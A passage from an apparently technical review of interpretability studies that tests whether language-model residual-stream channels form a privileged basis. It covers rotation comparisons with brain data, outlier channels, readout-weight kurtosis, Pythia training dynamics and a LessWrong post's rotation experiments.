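| Ratings of words' emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The brain correlations were low even before rotation. Rotation reduced them from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, drops of 17% and 27%. Low values are expected because the data are so noisy that even at the most reliable points in the brain, responses correlated only about 0.09 and 0.13 from one scanning session to the next.

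The second brain result became marginal when de Varda and colleagues took the sign of the correlation into account in the matching. They traced this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where every channel moves in the same direction along one shared component. Native channels there cannot match brain responses of the opposite sign, while rotated channels can match responses of either sign.

### How far from the best axes?

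De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and the one they found beat the native axes for every model and every target. For the linguistic properties, the best rotations reached average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78. For brain responses across the whole language network, the native axes scored about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best rotation found. The search started from the native axes and improved them step by step, so better rotations may exist.

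De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but well short of the best. This is a fair description for the comparison between models, but the best rotation is a less informative limit for the linguistic properties. They point out that a single rotation worked almost as well across all 16 tasks as a separate rotation for each. But those tasks involve only 23 properties, and even the smallest streams have 768 channels, so a rotation can give each property its own axis as long as the directions for different properties are not too similar.

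A model has to represent far more than 23 properties. If its native axes encoded other features, such as topics or names, they could be meaningful and still score far below the best rotation for these 23.

### Could outlier channels explain the difference?

A single outlier channel can lower the match after rotation even if all the other axes are arbitrary, because the rotation spreads it over every channel, where it acts as noise for any target unrelated to it. If the outlier supplies a fraction $f$ of the variance over sentences, a correlation of $r$ falls to about

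$$r\sqrt{1-f}.$$

If the outlier's share $f$ is 0.15, a correlation of 0.27 falls to 0.25, and this drop equals the whole difference between models. The outlier might need a somewhat larger share to produce the same drop, because the matching procedure can select rotated channels that happen to contain little of it. But shares of this size are plausible in models with strong outlier channels.

De Varda and colleagues removed one source of this problem by leaving out the first token of every sentence, and the last when it was punctuation or a special token. The enormous vectors at these positions had inflated their results. Leaving them out excludes most massive activations, but not outlier channels.

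They also standardized each channel, but they don't say whether they did this before or after the rotation. Standardizing first gives every channel the same variance, so an outlier channel contributes at most one part in 768 and the problem disappears. Standardizing afterwards changes nothing, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Repeating the comparison without the largest channels would be an easy way to settle the matter, but their supplement doesn't include this.

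If an outlier caused the drop, the result would be another sign of that outlier's unusual size, not evidence that ordinary channels have similar roles in different models.

### Kurtosis of readout weights

De Varda and colleagues' other test is less exposed to this problem. For each linguistic property, they trained a linear readout, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of the channels, and computed the excess kurtosis of the weights. If a property depends mainly on a few channels, a few weights are large and the kurtosis is high. They used ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, so rotating the activations just rotates the weights, apart from the effect of standardization. Random rotations should give an excess kurtosis near 0.

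In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis in the native axes than after random rotations. De Varda and colleagues standardized the channels before fitting the readout, so differences in scale would not produce heavy tails in the weights. A large channel unrelated to the property would not cause the higher kurtosis, because it would receive a weight near zero.

This is the most direct link in their study between heavy tails and meaning, because the statistic describes where a known property lies. But their interpretation, that a few channels carry almost all of the weight, holds only when the kurtosis is very high. If 767 weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the 768th is 10, the excess kurtosis is about 9.6, yet the large weight supplies only 12% of the total squared weight. It would also help to know whether different properties rely on different channels, since one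 channel useful for every task could raise the kurtosis each time.

The readouts are also fitted by the researchers and are not part of the model, so a property may be easy to read from a few channels even if the model's own layers read it from many.

### When the difference appears

De Varda and colleagues tested whether training creates the special axes by following pairs of Pythia models through training. They used one pair at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the two models in each pair differed in random seed and data order. Before training, the match was 0.003 higher in the native axes than in rotated ones, which could be chance. By the end, the difference averaged 0.014 and had grown at all five sizes. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

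In the four larger sizes, the match scores for native, rotated and optimized axes all peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. Meanwhile, the advantage of the native axes grew slowly. This helps explain why the two 2023 studies disagree, because two networks can become less alike unit by unit while their native axes become more important relative to rotated ones.

The timing suggests that training is responsible, but it doesn't show which part of training. De Varda and colleagues suspect Adam, because it treats the weights from MLP neurons to each channel separately. If a channel receives most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to the same things they do. Different models may develop similar neurons, whose axes are privileged, and their channels may be similar as a result. Adam would then affect where features lie, as well as helping to produce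 large channels.

This account is plausible, but the study did not vary the optimizer. The matching test would be more informative on pairs of models, one trained with Adam and the other with OrthoAdam, which uses random axes. Outlier channels also develop during training, so the growth over time doesn't distinguish this account from the simpler explanation that these channels cause the difference.

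De Varda and colleagues note that the native axes of vision networks and sensory areas of the brain are much closer to the best possible axes than those of language models are. They suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same units for many purposes. For the artificial networks, a simpler explanation is that the residual stream has no nonlinear function acting on each channel. A language model's MLP neurons would be a fairer comparison with vision networks. Other research that de Varda and colleagues cite found that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from features extracted by a separate network.

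### Special directions that are not axes

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda proposed a different meaning of "privileged". Guda took the direction in the output matrix for the token the model was about to predict, removed it from the residual stream, found the directions along which the rest varied most between prompts, and grouped them by variance.

To test what the groups do, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one group at every step while the model wrote a continuation. Rotating the group with the highest variance changed the first token in 64% of the continuations. Rotating the next group changed the text after five or six tokens on average, and rotating 12 random dimensions changed it after about 23. Rotating the first group also changed the kind of response more often, for example from continuing a story to asking about it.

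Rotating the stream and the weights together would leave every angle and variance that Guda measured unchanged, so these results don't show whether the native axes form a privileged basis. They concern directions that matter to the model's function, which any trained network must have.

The controls are also weak for the claim that the predicted token organizes the stream. The groups differ in variance by construction, so scrambling the first group moves the activations furthest, which alone could make the text change sooner. Guda acknowledges that the random group is not a clean control and suggests repeating the geometric analysis with other tokens in place of the predicted one.

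Guda also calls it striking that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. But a random direction in a stream of 4,096 channels typically lies more than 89 degrees from any given axis, so the predicted direction is closer to the main directions than chance would put it, rather than unusually far from them.
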